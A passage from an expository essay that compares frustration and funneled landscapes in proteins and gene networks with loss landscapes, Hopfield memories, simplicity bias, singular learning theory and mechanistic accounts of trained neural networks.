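They also combined most of the epithelial regulators into one node and most of the mesenchymal ones into another. This reduced the network to 10 nodes and 43 edges, and the marker genes kept nearly the same pattern. In the 72-node EMT network, the merging procedure grouped genes that belong to the same biological pathway, although its only input was the network.

Merging works because the members of a group rise and fall together. Their average carries almost the same information as the separate values, and removing one member leaves others that act in the same direction.

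### Why the wiring is hard to infer

For the same reason, we can infer little about a network's wiring from its behaviour. For example, three networks without conflict can be wired differently and have the same two stable states, all on and all off. In the first, A activates B and B activates C. In the second, A activates both B and C. In the third, A activates both B and C, and B also activates C. Even perfect measurements of the stable states could not distinguish these networks.

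If an experimenter forces B off when all three genes are on, C turns off in the first network but stays on in the second and in the third, where its two inputs now cancel. This intervention distinguishes the first network from the other two, but not the second from the third. The frustrated network in the table is easier to identify, because only it has a stable state with A and B on and C off.

Tripathi and colleagues use this to explain why a comparison of twelve algorithms that infer regulatory networks from gene activity found little agreement among them, even on the same data. If many different networks produce nearly the same activity, measuring more cells in more detail will not reveal which one is correct. The researchers recommend building imperfect models that make testable predictions and designing experiments to determine the connections.

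Low frustration is probably only one of the obstacles to inferring a gene network's wiring. Maizels and Briscoe (2026), in *Gene regulatory networks*, report that inference methods often do no better than simple baselines or random guessing. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible networks. Ten genes have 100 possible interactions and more than 10³⁰ possible wirings, but deleting each gene in turn gives only 11 conditions to compare, including the normal one. A frustrated network of this size would be hard to infer too. Still, a short description of what a gene network does can leave its mechanism almost entirely undetermined, and the same could be true of artificial networks.

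### Signalling and metabolic networks

Not all networks inside cells have low frustration. Iacono and Altafini (2010), in *Monotonicity, frustration, and ordered response*, compared four gene regulatory networks with two signalling networks, which pass messages within the cell, and two metabolic networks of chemical reactions. For each network, they estimated the smallest number of frustrated edges possible in any state, stable or not, and compared it with the number after randomly reshuffling the signs. *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks* later calculated this minimum exactly for two gene regulatory networks and two signalling networks.

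| Network | Type | Edges | Fewest frustrated edges | Average after reshuffling signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Gene regulation | 1,080 | 41 (4%) | 124 (12%) |
| *E. coli* | Gene regulation | 3,215 | 371 (12%) | 653 (20%) |
| Growth factor receptor (EGFR) | Signalling | 779 | 193 (25%) | 149 (19%) |
| Macrophage | Signalling | 1,425 | 332 (23%) | 256 (18%) |

*Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks* (2017) confirms that the gene networks have far less frustration than chance would produce, and that the signalling networks have more than chance would. The metabolic network of *E. coli* is close to chance, with between 912 and 1,017 frustrated edges, compared with about 1,007 after reshuffling.

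Iacono and Altafini suggest that evolution has removed conflict where mistakes waste a lot of energy and time. Making a protein from a gene takes far more of both than a single signalling event. Conflict may even be useful in signalling and metabolism, since it allows more varied behaviour over time.

Their data also suggest a simpler cause of low frustration. In *E. coli*, 71 per cent of transcription factors only activate or only inhibit their targets. Reversing the label of a factor that only inhibits turns all its outgoing edges into activating ones, so this consistency alone reduces frustration. It probably does not explain the results for cell-type networks, because Tripathi and colleagues made their random networks by swapping the targets of edges, which should leave each regulator with the same mix of signs.

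The contrast between network types may also come from how researchers represent the networks. Iacono and Altafini had to represent gene regulation as overall effects of one gene on another, but they represented signalling and metabolism reaction by reaction. Consider a reaction in which A and B combine to form C. More A means more C but less B, because the reaction uses up B. Likewise, more B means more C but less A. The three edges therefore form a frustrated triangle, with two positive signs and one negative. A diagram of overall effects might show only the two positive edges to C. Iacono and Altafini acknowledge that this difference in detail could fully explain their result.

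### Networks drawn by people

Researchers assembled the cell-type networks from published experiments, often to explain a choice between two known cell types. They may have looked harder for interactions that fit this choice and left out some that did not. This would lower frustration in the model network, whether or not frustration is low in the cell.

To address this concern, Tripathi and colleagues used an algorithm to infer a network of 138 nodes and 451 edges from gene activity in 61 breast tumours. This network also had low frustration and a high PC1 share, while networks inferred from shuffled data did not have a high PC1 share. But, as the researchers note, the tumour data already varied mainly along one dimension. An algorithm that looks for genes that vary together will tend to infer a consistently wired network from such data. By the researchers' own argument, gene activity is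 also poor evidence of which edges are real.

Gene activity is better evidence for simple behaviour than for low frustration. In data from cancer cell lines and normal lung tissue, Hari and colleagues found that the first principal component (PC1) explained much more of the variance among genes that distinguish two cell types than among random genes. The analysis did not require a network model, although researchers had chosen the genes for their ability to separate the cell types.

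The *E. coli* network is probably the best evidence for low frustration itself, because it comes from a database that covers the whole organism rather than one choice between cell types. But the gene networks that Iacono and Altafini studied include a known regulator for fewer than half of the genes, and the two warn that data from more complex organisms could overturn the result.

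## What in a neural network corresponds to a folding protein

An artificial neural network, like a gene network, consists of units that raise or lower one another's activity. To compare it with a folding protein, we have to decide which part of the network corresponds to the protein's conformation and which to its sequence. A protein's conformation changes in a fraction of a second, and its sequence changes over many generations. A neural network also changes on two timescales. Its activations change with every input, and training changes its weights over hours or months. Either process could correspond to folding.

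| | Protein | Training as folding | Processing as folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Conformation | Weights | Activations |
| What stays fixed meanwhile | Sequence | Training data and network design | Weights |
| What falls | Energy | Loss | In most networks, nothing |
| Where the process ends | Native state | Trained weights | Output |
| What produced the fixed part | Evolution | People | Training |

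Much of the physics literature on neural networks compares training to protein folding, though some recent work, such as *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026), deliberately does not. Comparing training to folding helps explain why training succeeds. But whether the finished network computes in a simple way is a question about its processing, so in that case processing corresponds to folding and training corresponds to evolution.

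### The loss as a spin glass

A network's loss landscape is its loss as a function of its weights. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to explain why training large networks so rarely ends in a bad local minimum. They considered a network in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's output is a sum over paths, each running from one input through one unit in every intermediate layer to the output. A path contributes its input's value multiplied by all the weights along it, or nothing if any unit on it outputs zero. A network with 100 inputs, two intermediate layers of 50 units and one output has 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 paths, but only 7,550 weights.

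Choromanska and colleagues then made several simplifying assumptions. They treated the input values on different paths as independent random numbers, although in this example 2,500 paths start from each input. Every path had the same probability of being active, whatever the input. They also assumed that a small set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the connections, could do the work of the full set, and they fixed the sum of the squared weights. Apart from constants, the loss is then

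L = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X_ij…k · w_i·w_j···w_k,

where H is the number of layers of weights, each term multiplies H weights together, and the X are random numbers. Λ is the number of distinct weights, which the model sets to the H-th root of the number of paths, or 63 in the example. This is the energy of a spin glass whose spins can take any value, not only ±1, and interact in groups of H.

Mathematicians had already worked out where such a landscape has its critical points, the places where the slope is zero. For large Λ, nearly all the local minima lie in a narrow band that starts at the lowest possible loss and ends at

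L = −2Λ·√((H−1)/H).

With three layers of weights, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so a typical local minimum is within about 1.5 per cent of the lowest one. Above the band, almost every critical point is a saddle with many downhill directions, which training can usually escape. Getting from another minimum to the lowest one would take time exponential in Λ, because the barriers between them grow in proportion to Λ.

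This landscape is glassy rather than funneled. Unlike a random protein chain, a network can end up in any of the low minima and still work well, so successful training is not evidence of low frustration.

To test the model, Choromanska and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 500 intermediate units on shrunken images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. As the networks grew, their losses on new images clustered more tightly, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so finding a slightly deeper minimum mattered less for performance on new images.

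The agreement is only qualitative, and Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions possibly unrealistic. Assuming random inputs leaves out the regularities in real data. Studies also disagree about the effect of depth. In *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018) calculated that adding layers to a spin-glass model without adding weights reduces the number of critical points. But in direct counts on small networks, the number of minima increased with depth.

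### Funnels and connected valleys

Some of those counts come from *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort, Lee and Wales, 2020), which applied methods that chemists had developed for molecules to small networks with different numbers of layers, trained on three datasets. The procedure is to find as many local minima of the loss as possible, then the lowest passes between them. The results form a tree in which each branch ends at the loss of one minimum, and two branches join at the height of the lowest pass between their minima. A funneled landscape looks like one trunk with short side branches, while a glassy landscape has several large limbs that join only near the top.

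Shallow networks and networks with plenty of training data had landscapes with a single funnel. Deep networks with little data had many more minima, but with similar losses and low barriers between them, so training can move through the landscape without getting trapped at a high loss. Verpoort and colleagues distinguish this landscape from that of a structural glass, such as window glass, in which high barriers separate groups of minima.

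*Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more glass-like landscape. They grouped trained networks with one intermediate layer by the similarity of their weights and found nested clusters, like those among the low-energy states of a spin glass. But some distances between trained networks reflect only the order of their units. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same. A layer of 50 units can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, and each ordering is a separate point on the landscape.

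Once researchers correct for such symmetries, many of the barriers shrink or disappear. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) aligns the internal parts of independently trained networks, including versions of the language model GPT-2, and then connects their weights by a straight line along which the loss rises little or not at all. Paths that bend can connect networks without this alignment. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a method that reliably finds low-loss paths, and suggests that all solutions found by ordinary training may lie in one connected region. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends such results from image classifiers to models that generate data and models that learn which examples belong together.

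The solution that training finds also depends on the optimization method. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four kinds of network on MNIST, each with roughly 10,000 weights. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, with a method that uses all the examples and also accounts for the landscape's curvature. For each method they kept the best 48 of 75 runs and searched for low-loss paths between the solutions. The solutions from stochastic gradient descent were closer together, with lower barriers between them. The other method reached deeper and more isolated minima, which did worse on new images unless training stopped early. A network's deepest minimum may merely fit accidents of the training data, unlike a protein's, which is normally its working structure.

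Training can be glassy even when the barriers between finished networks are low. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly. The researchers copied a network at different points in training and measured how quickly the copies drifted apart. Copies made at the start soon diverged, while those made later stayed almost identical for a long time. Glasses age similarly, becoming harder to disturb as they get older.

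Unlike a protein's funnel, a connected valley has no unique bottom, so training can be easy even though the final weights are unpredictable.

### Easy to train and easy to describe

Even a perfect funnel in the loss would not give a short description of the trained network. If training corresponds to folding, the counterpart of Q would measure how similar the current weights are to the final ones. Calculating Q requires the native structure, and calculating its counterpart would likewise require all the final weights, which are what we want to describe more briefly.

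Training can also succeed when no short description exists. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (Wendin, Larsson and Altafini, 2025) mentions earlier experiments in which large networks fit their training images perfectly even when the labels were random. Suppose 50,000 images are each randomly given one of ten labels. Any description of a network that reproduces these labels must contain about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂10), and twice as many images would need twice as many bits. A network trained on true labels could reach the same loss with a function that has a much shorter description.

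The reverse can happen too. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Specifying a function that computes the parity of some subset of n bits takes only n more bits, one for each input bit to mark whether it counts. A neural network of modest size can represent the function exactly. But no method that relies on average slopes, as gradient descent does, can learn an unknown parity in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n.

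Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that this difficulty need not come from bad local minima. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in a branching tree of multiplications and can represent parity. They proved that for any function such a network can represent exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum. From any worse point, a path leads to lower loss without ever going uphill.

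Parity is hard to learn because the loss landscape is too flat. Near a half-learned solution for parity on n bits, there is a saddle where a small step of size r lowers the loss by at most an amount proportional to r^(n/2). For 40 bits and a step of 0.1, r^(n/2) is 10⁻²⁰. A downhill path exists, but the slope is too slight to follow, much as on the golf course in Levinthal's problem. A network that is easy to describe can therefore be nearly impossible to train, even though it can be easy to train a network to memorise random labels.

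### Weights as a sequence

If processing an input corresponds to folding, a trained network corresponds to an already evolved protein. Its weights stay fixed while its activations respond to each input, just as a protein's amino acid sequence stays fixed while the chain folds. We can then ask whether a few numbers are enough to track the activations from input to output, and whether training has made this possible by removing conflict among the weights.

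Wendin and colleagues measured this conflict much as Iacono and Altafini had for gene networks. They looked for the assignment of +1 or −1 to each unit that minimizes frustration, but counted each connection in proportion to the size of its weight. Trained image classifiers had less frustration than versions with shuffled weights, though all had some.

In a network with no frustration, raising one input can push each unit in only one direction. This makes the network's behaviour more predictable, but it doesn't make its description short. A network whose weights are all positive has no frustration, yet it may have a million weights of unrelated sizes. Low frustration simplifies protein folding partly because the native contacts have similar strengths, and a network would need some comparable regularity to have a short description.

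Most modern networks also have no energy to compare with a protein's. They pass an input through a fixed series of layers, and no quantity has to decrease along the way. A network may also have to produce thousands of different outputs, whereas a typical protein has one native state.

### A memory with an energy

In one kind of network, processing an input does lower an energy. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982 as a model of memory. It has N units, and each unit S_i is either +1 or −1, like a spin. The network stores P patterns, each a list of N such values. If ξ_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ, the weight between units i and j is

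J_ij = (1/N)·Σ ξ_i^μ·ξ_j^μ,

with the sum over all the patterns. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version of it. The units update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its total weighted input. No update can raise the energy

E = −½·Σ J_ij·S_i·S_j,

where the sum covers all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. The network therefore moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum.

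The counterpart of Q is the overlap with a stored pattern,

m_μ = (1/N)·Σ ξ_i^μ·S_i.

It is 1 when every unit matches the pattern and about 0 when the network is unrelated to it. If 80 per cent of the units match, the overlap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Inserting the weights into the energy gives

E = −(N/2)·Σ m_μ² + P/2.

When a network stores a single pattern, its energy depends only on its overlap with that pattern, just as the energy of a chain with equally strong native contacts and no others depends only on Q. The network also has no frustration. As with a gene network without conflict, relabelling some of the units makes it equivalent to a ferromagnet.

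Each additional pattern makes the weights more of a compromise among the stored patterns. When the network is exactly in one of these patterns, the input to each unit is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus a contribution from all the other patterns. If the patterns are random, this contribution behaves like noise with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). A unit flips to the wrong value when the noise opposes the correct value and has a magnitude greater than 1. The table applies this to a network of 1,000 units, with the last column taken from the theory of very large networks.

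| Stored patterns | Patterns per unit | Noise | Units that would flip at first | Units wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 138 | 0.138 | 0.37 | About 4 | About 16 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.45 | About 13 | Pattern lost |

Every unit that flips adds to the noise in the others. Up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, the errors stop after a few flips. Above that limit, they cause further errors until the network leaves the pattern and settles in a spin-glass state that barely resembles it. All the patterns become unstable at nearly the same point, so an overloaded network loses old patterns as well as new ones. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated this limit in 1985 with methods from the theory of spin glasses.

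Their theory also shows that a stored pattern need not have the lowest energy. Above about 0.05 patterns per unit, some spin-glass states have lower energy, but the network can still recall a pattern if it starts close enough to it. Levinthal suspected that a protein's native state need not have the lowest energy either.

Here the comparison with proteins is more than an analogy, and Wolynes's group has also applied ideas from neural networks to proteins. In the late 1980s they began to model proteins with an energy function that works like an associative memory, with known protein structures as the stored patterns. According to Parra and colleagues, this work led to AWSEM, a simplified energy function that can predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

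One coordinate leaves out more about a memory network than about a protein, because the overlap with one pattern describes only one act of recall. Describing everything a network of 1,000 units can recall at its storage limit takes all 138 patterns, or 138,000 bits. This is still much shorter than the list of its 499,500 weights, which takes 2.3 million bits at about 4.6 bits per weight. But if the patterns are random, no description can be much shorter than the patterns themselves, however simple each act of recall may be.

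### Three meanings of compressible

Researchers who call a trained network simple or compressible may mean any of three things. The network has a short function if a few bits can specify its output for every input. It has few effective parameters if its behaviour depends on far fewer independent numbers than it has weights. It has a short mechanism if a brief account of its inner steps correctly predicts what the network does, including when someone alters one of those steps.

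Proteins have rough counterparts of all three. The native structure, like a function, is the result of a process and doesn't describe how it works. The SH3 variants built mostly from five kinds of amino acid show that a protein can fold with much less variety in its sequence, which is like having fewer effective parameters. Q comes closest to a short mechanism because it tracks how far folding has progressed.

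There is good evidence that networks can work with fewer effective parameters. Choromanska and colleagues trained one on a subset of MNIST while allowing each weight only three possible values, and its accuracy fell by less than 2.5 per cent. Each such weight takes 1.6 bits to store, compared with 32 bits for a standard floating-point number. They also cite work in which up to 95 per cent of a network's weights were redundant. But in a network with a billion weights, the remaining 5 per cent would still be 50 million numbers, with no explanation of how they work together.

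The difference between effective parameters and mechanism is clearer in an overloaded Hopfield memory. In a network of 1,000 units with 200 stored patterns, the patterns take up only 200,000 bits and determine all the weights exactly. But the network's overlaps with the patterns no longer predict where it will settle, because the spin-glass states don't closely resemble any of the patterns.

A short function does not guarantee a short mechanism either. For example, addition modulo 97 takes two numbers x and y from 0 to 96 and outputs the remainder when x + y is divided by 97. The rule fits on one line and covers 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of inputs. One network that computes it has two intermediate units for each pair, both of which switch on only when that pair appears. A coin toss for each pair decides which of its two units is connected to the correct output, and the other is left unconnected.

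The network gives the right answer however the coins fall. But if an experimenter switches off one of the intermediate units, we need to know the coin toss for that unit's pair to predict whether the network will make a mistake. A description that predicts every such experiment correctly must therefore contain 9,409 random bits, although the function can be written in one line. Calling the network a lookup table with spare units is short and true, but does not identify the spare units. How short a description of the mechanism can be therefore depends on which experiments it has to predict.

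This network is contrived, and training might never produce anything like it. But real networks trained on the same task also show how little the function fixes the weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports continuous paths through weight space between independently trained networks that add modulo 97. Accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent along any of these paths. The networks on a path may all use the same method or several different ones, and we cannot tell which from their answers alone.

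## Pressures in training that favour compressible networks

Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if one has memorised the examples and the other has learned a general rule. If training tends to produce compressible networks, something other than the loss must favour them, much as selection for a stable native state favours sequences with little conflict. It could be the amount of weight space that compressible solutions occupy, the noise in training, or a penalty or limit on the weights.

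### Simple functions fill more of weight space

Even before training, a network with random weights is more likely to compute a simple function than one might expect. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of the four possible inputs. Only one of them outputs 1 for no input, while six output 1 for exactly two inputs. But if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit is equally likely to output 1 for none, one, two or three of the four inputs. The function that always outputs 0 therefore fills a quarter of weight space, rather than the sixteenth it would fill if all 16 functions were equally likely.

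*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that single units are biased toward functions that give the same output for most inputs. A year earlier, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported on a network with seven inputs and two intermediate layers of 40 units. When its weights were chosen at random, every function that came up often was simple. But researchers could not change the strength of the bias toward simple functions much in such networks, so they could not rule out that some other property made the networks do well on new data.

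Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied a network's bias toward simple functions by changing the standard deviation σ of its initial weights. They used a 10-layer network in which each unit passes its sum through a smooth S-shaped function. When σ is large, such a network becomes chaotic and the bias weakens. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, which can be combined in 128 ways. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how well a standard compression method shortens its string, and sampled 100 million random sets of weights at each σ.

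With σ = 1, the probability of a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of such functions grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With σ = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks nearly always computed one.

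They then trained both networks to make no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the rest.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of random networks | Spread almost evenly | Mostly high |
| Errors on new inputs, simple target | Few | Many more |
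| Function that training usually found | Simpler than the target | More complex than the target |
| Errors on new inputs, very complex target | Many | Many |

A calculation that left out gradient descent predicted these outcomes well. It multiplied the share of weight space at each complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity would fit the training examples. In this small system, training behaves much like a random draw from all the weights that fit the data. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or on 5,000 small photographs. Larger σ gave more errors on new images, and in the digit networks it also made the functions produced by random weights more complex. The researchers could not repeat the full calculation for networks this large.

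The bias resembles designability, since a protein fold that suits many sequences is also easier to find by chance, but the bias is far stronger. In the lattice survey of 27-bead chains, the most designable fold had at least 29 times the average number of sequences, whereas the factor for the simplest functions was 10²⁵ even in the less biased network.

Simplicity bias acts on whole functions, so it favours compressible networks only in the first sense, that the function they compute has a short description. A function's share of weight space includes every network that computes it, by whatever method. For addition modulo 97, that includes both the lookup table with spare units and a network with a neat method. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases in the training process that their calculation does not cover.

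### The volume around a solution

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory applies the same idea to individual solutions by measuring how much the weights can change before the loss rises noticeably. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all d weights, λ = d/2, and each direction in which the weights can move freely lowers λ.

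Two losses, each with two weights, show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of area πε. The loss (w₁·w₂)² comes from a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value, so the low-loss region is a cross along both axes. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

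| | w₁² + w₂² | (w₁·w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| Area with loss below 10⁻² | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| Area with loss below 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| Area with loss below 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the cross is 10,000 times as large as the disc, although both networks have two weights. (The logarithm in the formula changes the area only slowly and does not affect λ.)

In Bayesian learning, the probability of a set of weights after n training examples is proportional to exp(−n·loss), provided that all weights were equally likely at first. Most of the probability around a solution comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of its minimum L. Their volume is about n^−λ, so the total probability is about exp(−nL)·n^−λ. The negative logarithm of this is the solution's free energy,

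F ≈ n·L + λ·log n.

The first term corresponds to energy and the second to entropy, as in a protein's free energy E − TS. Suppose one solution has a λ of 50 and another has a λ of 100 but a loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the second solution's lower loss reduces the first term by 100, but its larger λ increases the second term by 50 × ln 10,000, or about 460, so the first solution is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 576, so the second solution is more probable.

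If two solutions have equal loss, λ alone determines which one is favoured. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to predict which of several algorithms a network will learn, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as selection between regions of weight space with different λ. The simpler solution has an advantage because it occupies a larger volume of weight space, whereas minimally frustrated proteins have to be selected from among more numerous frustrated sequences.

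### Does λ measure compressibility?

A larger volume also means a shorter description, because the weights need less precision. Pointing to the disc in the table at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 bits, and pointing to the cross takes 7. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a general version of this. If a sender first transmits the weights and then uses them to encode n examples, the message can be as short as λ·log n above the ideal length, apart from smaller terms. They also argue, less formally, that storing a trained network to within a loss of ε takes about

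(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. For an ε of 10⁻⁶, this is 10 bits if λ = d/2 and 5 bits if λ is half as large.

They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. They rounded all of a model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. To estimate λ, they moved the weights randomly near the trained solution and measured the average rise in loss. Each direction constrained by the data adds the same amount to this rise, just as each vibration in a warm solid has the same average energy, while unconstrained directions add nothing.

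In models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, copies with a larger estimated λ needed more values. Straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, although the researchers left some copies out of the fits. The fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Other kinds of compression matched λ less closely. For example, when the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the compression limit of the largest model stopped changing late in training. The estimates of λ also depend on how strongly the weights wander, which in theory they should not.

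The Pythia models became less compressible during training. This is consistent with the free-energy formula, in which a large enough drop in loss outweighs an increase in λ, and a given drop counts for more when there are more data. Volume favours the more compressible of two solutions with similar losses, but it does not prevent a network from adding detail that improves its predictions.

The theory's other weakness is that it describes Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) calls this a limit on its use. The results of Mingard and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because gradient descent agreed closely with the Bayesian calculation, but their network was tiny compared with a language model.

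A small λ means few effective parameters, but it reveals little about the mechanism. In small networks, the estimated λ jumps during training when a new piece of internal structure forms. Such measurements can show where to look, but according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), they cannot by themselves reveal which computation has changed. *Math for AI safety* mentions that related methods have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

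### Noise and weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because each step uses only a few examples. This noise disturbs the weights, which correspond to the interactions between spins in the systems of Sakata and colleagues, so it is more like mutation than thermal noise. Thermal noise disturbed the spins themselves, which correspond to a network's activations, and funnels evolved only within a certain range of it. The noise in gradient descent favours solutions that still work when the weights change a little, and these have a small λ.

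The two kinds of robustness can occur together, as they did in the evolved spin systems. Dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, is a closer counterpart of thermal noise. It could reduce conflict among the remaining units, but it could also lead a network to keep spare copies of what it computes, which would make its mechanism longer to describe.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. In ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of three weights whose product is 1. The smallest possible sum of their squares is 3, which occurs when all three have the same size. If the signal is split between two separate chains, each with a product of ½, the smallest possible sum is about 3.8. Weight decay therefore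 favours using one chain. With only two weights per chain, the smallest sum is 2 in both cases, so the preference appears only in deeper networks.

Weight decay also removes connections that do nothing useful, because no gradient restores them as they shrink. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (2026) tested this by adding random false connections to networks whose connections otherwise follow known molecular interactions in cells. Training tended to prune the false connections, and more so with stronger weight decay. This is evidence that training reduces the number of effective parameters, though people had largely chosen the wiring of these networks in advance.

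### From a glass to an ordered state

If training lowers conflict among the weights, a network should look less like a spin glass afterwards. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, checked this by treating each unit as a spin and each weight as the interaction between two spins in neighbouring layers. They proved that this mapping turns a network with random weights into a layered spin glass. If each layer has N units and the weights have a variance of C/N, the spins of a very deep network freeze below a temperature of √(2C).

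They then trained networks with three intermediate layers of 512 units to classify MNIST digits. One version used units that could output only +1 or −1, to match the spins, and misclassified 2.7 per cent of new digits. The other used standard units and misclassified 1.9 per cent. At many points in training, the researchers used the current weights to calculate the temperature at which the spins would first become ordered as they cooled, and how many ordered arrangements would appear at that temperature.

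Before training, a very large number of arrangements appeared simultaneously, as in a glass. Soon after training began, a single arrangement and its mirror image stood out from the rest. The ordering temperature then rose as a power of the training time, but more slowly once the error on new digits levelled off. With training steps 100 times smaller, the change could be seen as it happened. The temperature stayed about the same for several passes through the data, then began to rise at roughly the moment when the single arrangement separated from the others.

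A sequence with a strong native bias likewise has one state that becomes stable before the chain can freeze. But the calculation holds only near the ordering temperature, and many competing arrangements could still appear at lower temperatures. The network also never relaxes toward the ordered arrangement when it processes a digit, and one arrangement cannot represent ten digits. Training adds a few strong patterns to the weights and leaves the random background almost unchanged. The network has few effective parameters only if it can work without that background, which this experiment did not test.

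### Networks that settle like proteins

The comparison is more direct for networks that do relax. *The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2023) studies networks of springs or electrical resistors that learn. A spring network settles into the state with the lowest elastic energy, and a resistor network settles into the state that dissipates the least power. The input is a force or current applied at some points, the output is the movement or voltage at others, and learning adjusts the springs or resistors until the output is correct.

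A network's response to a weak input is the sum of the responses of its modes, which are independent patterns of movement. Each mode has a stiffness k, and a force f along it moves the network by f/k, so soft modes respond most. Suppose a network has 20 modes, each with a stiffness of 20. A random force excites them equally, and each accounts for 5 per cent of the squared response. If learning lowers one mode's stiffness to 2, its share rises to 84 per cent.

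Stern and colleagues derived how each training step changes the modes, and found that the softest mode becomes more aligned with the task and even softer. Simulations of 20-node networks, averaged over 150 trials, gave the same result. This happens without an added preference for simple responses. An untrained network responds much too weakly to the input, and softening a mode that already points in about the right direction is an efficient way to strengthen the response.

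*Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024) reports that 2 to 10 modes were enough to capture the response in four kinds of task. The soft mode can also show how the network works. In *Physical networks become what they learn* (2024), Stern, Guzman and colleagues trained a resistor network to copy a voltage difference from one pair of points to another. Training divided the network into high-voltage and low-voltage regions separated by a line of poor conductors. The researchers could find this line from the soft mode alone, without knowing the task, and changing the conductors along it damaged performance the most.

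This fully qualifies as a short mechanism because it predicts the effect of altering individual parts. It arises in networks with weak inputs, responses proportional to them, and only one or a few tasks. A network trained on several tasks may need a separate soft mode for each. A language model performs a great many tasks, and its response is far from proportional to its input.

### Addition as rotation

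The best-known short account of how an ordinary trained network works concerns modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out the method the networks had learned.

The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means rotating by one angle and then by the other. For a frequency k, the number x becomes the angle 2πkx/p, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. Standard trigonometric identities combine these into the sine and cosine for x + y. Each possible answer z then receives the score

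score(z) = Σ cos[2πk(x + y − z)/p],

where the sum covers the frequencies that the network uses. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so that answer scores highest.

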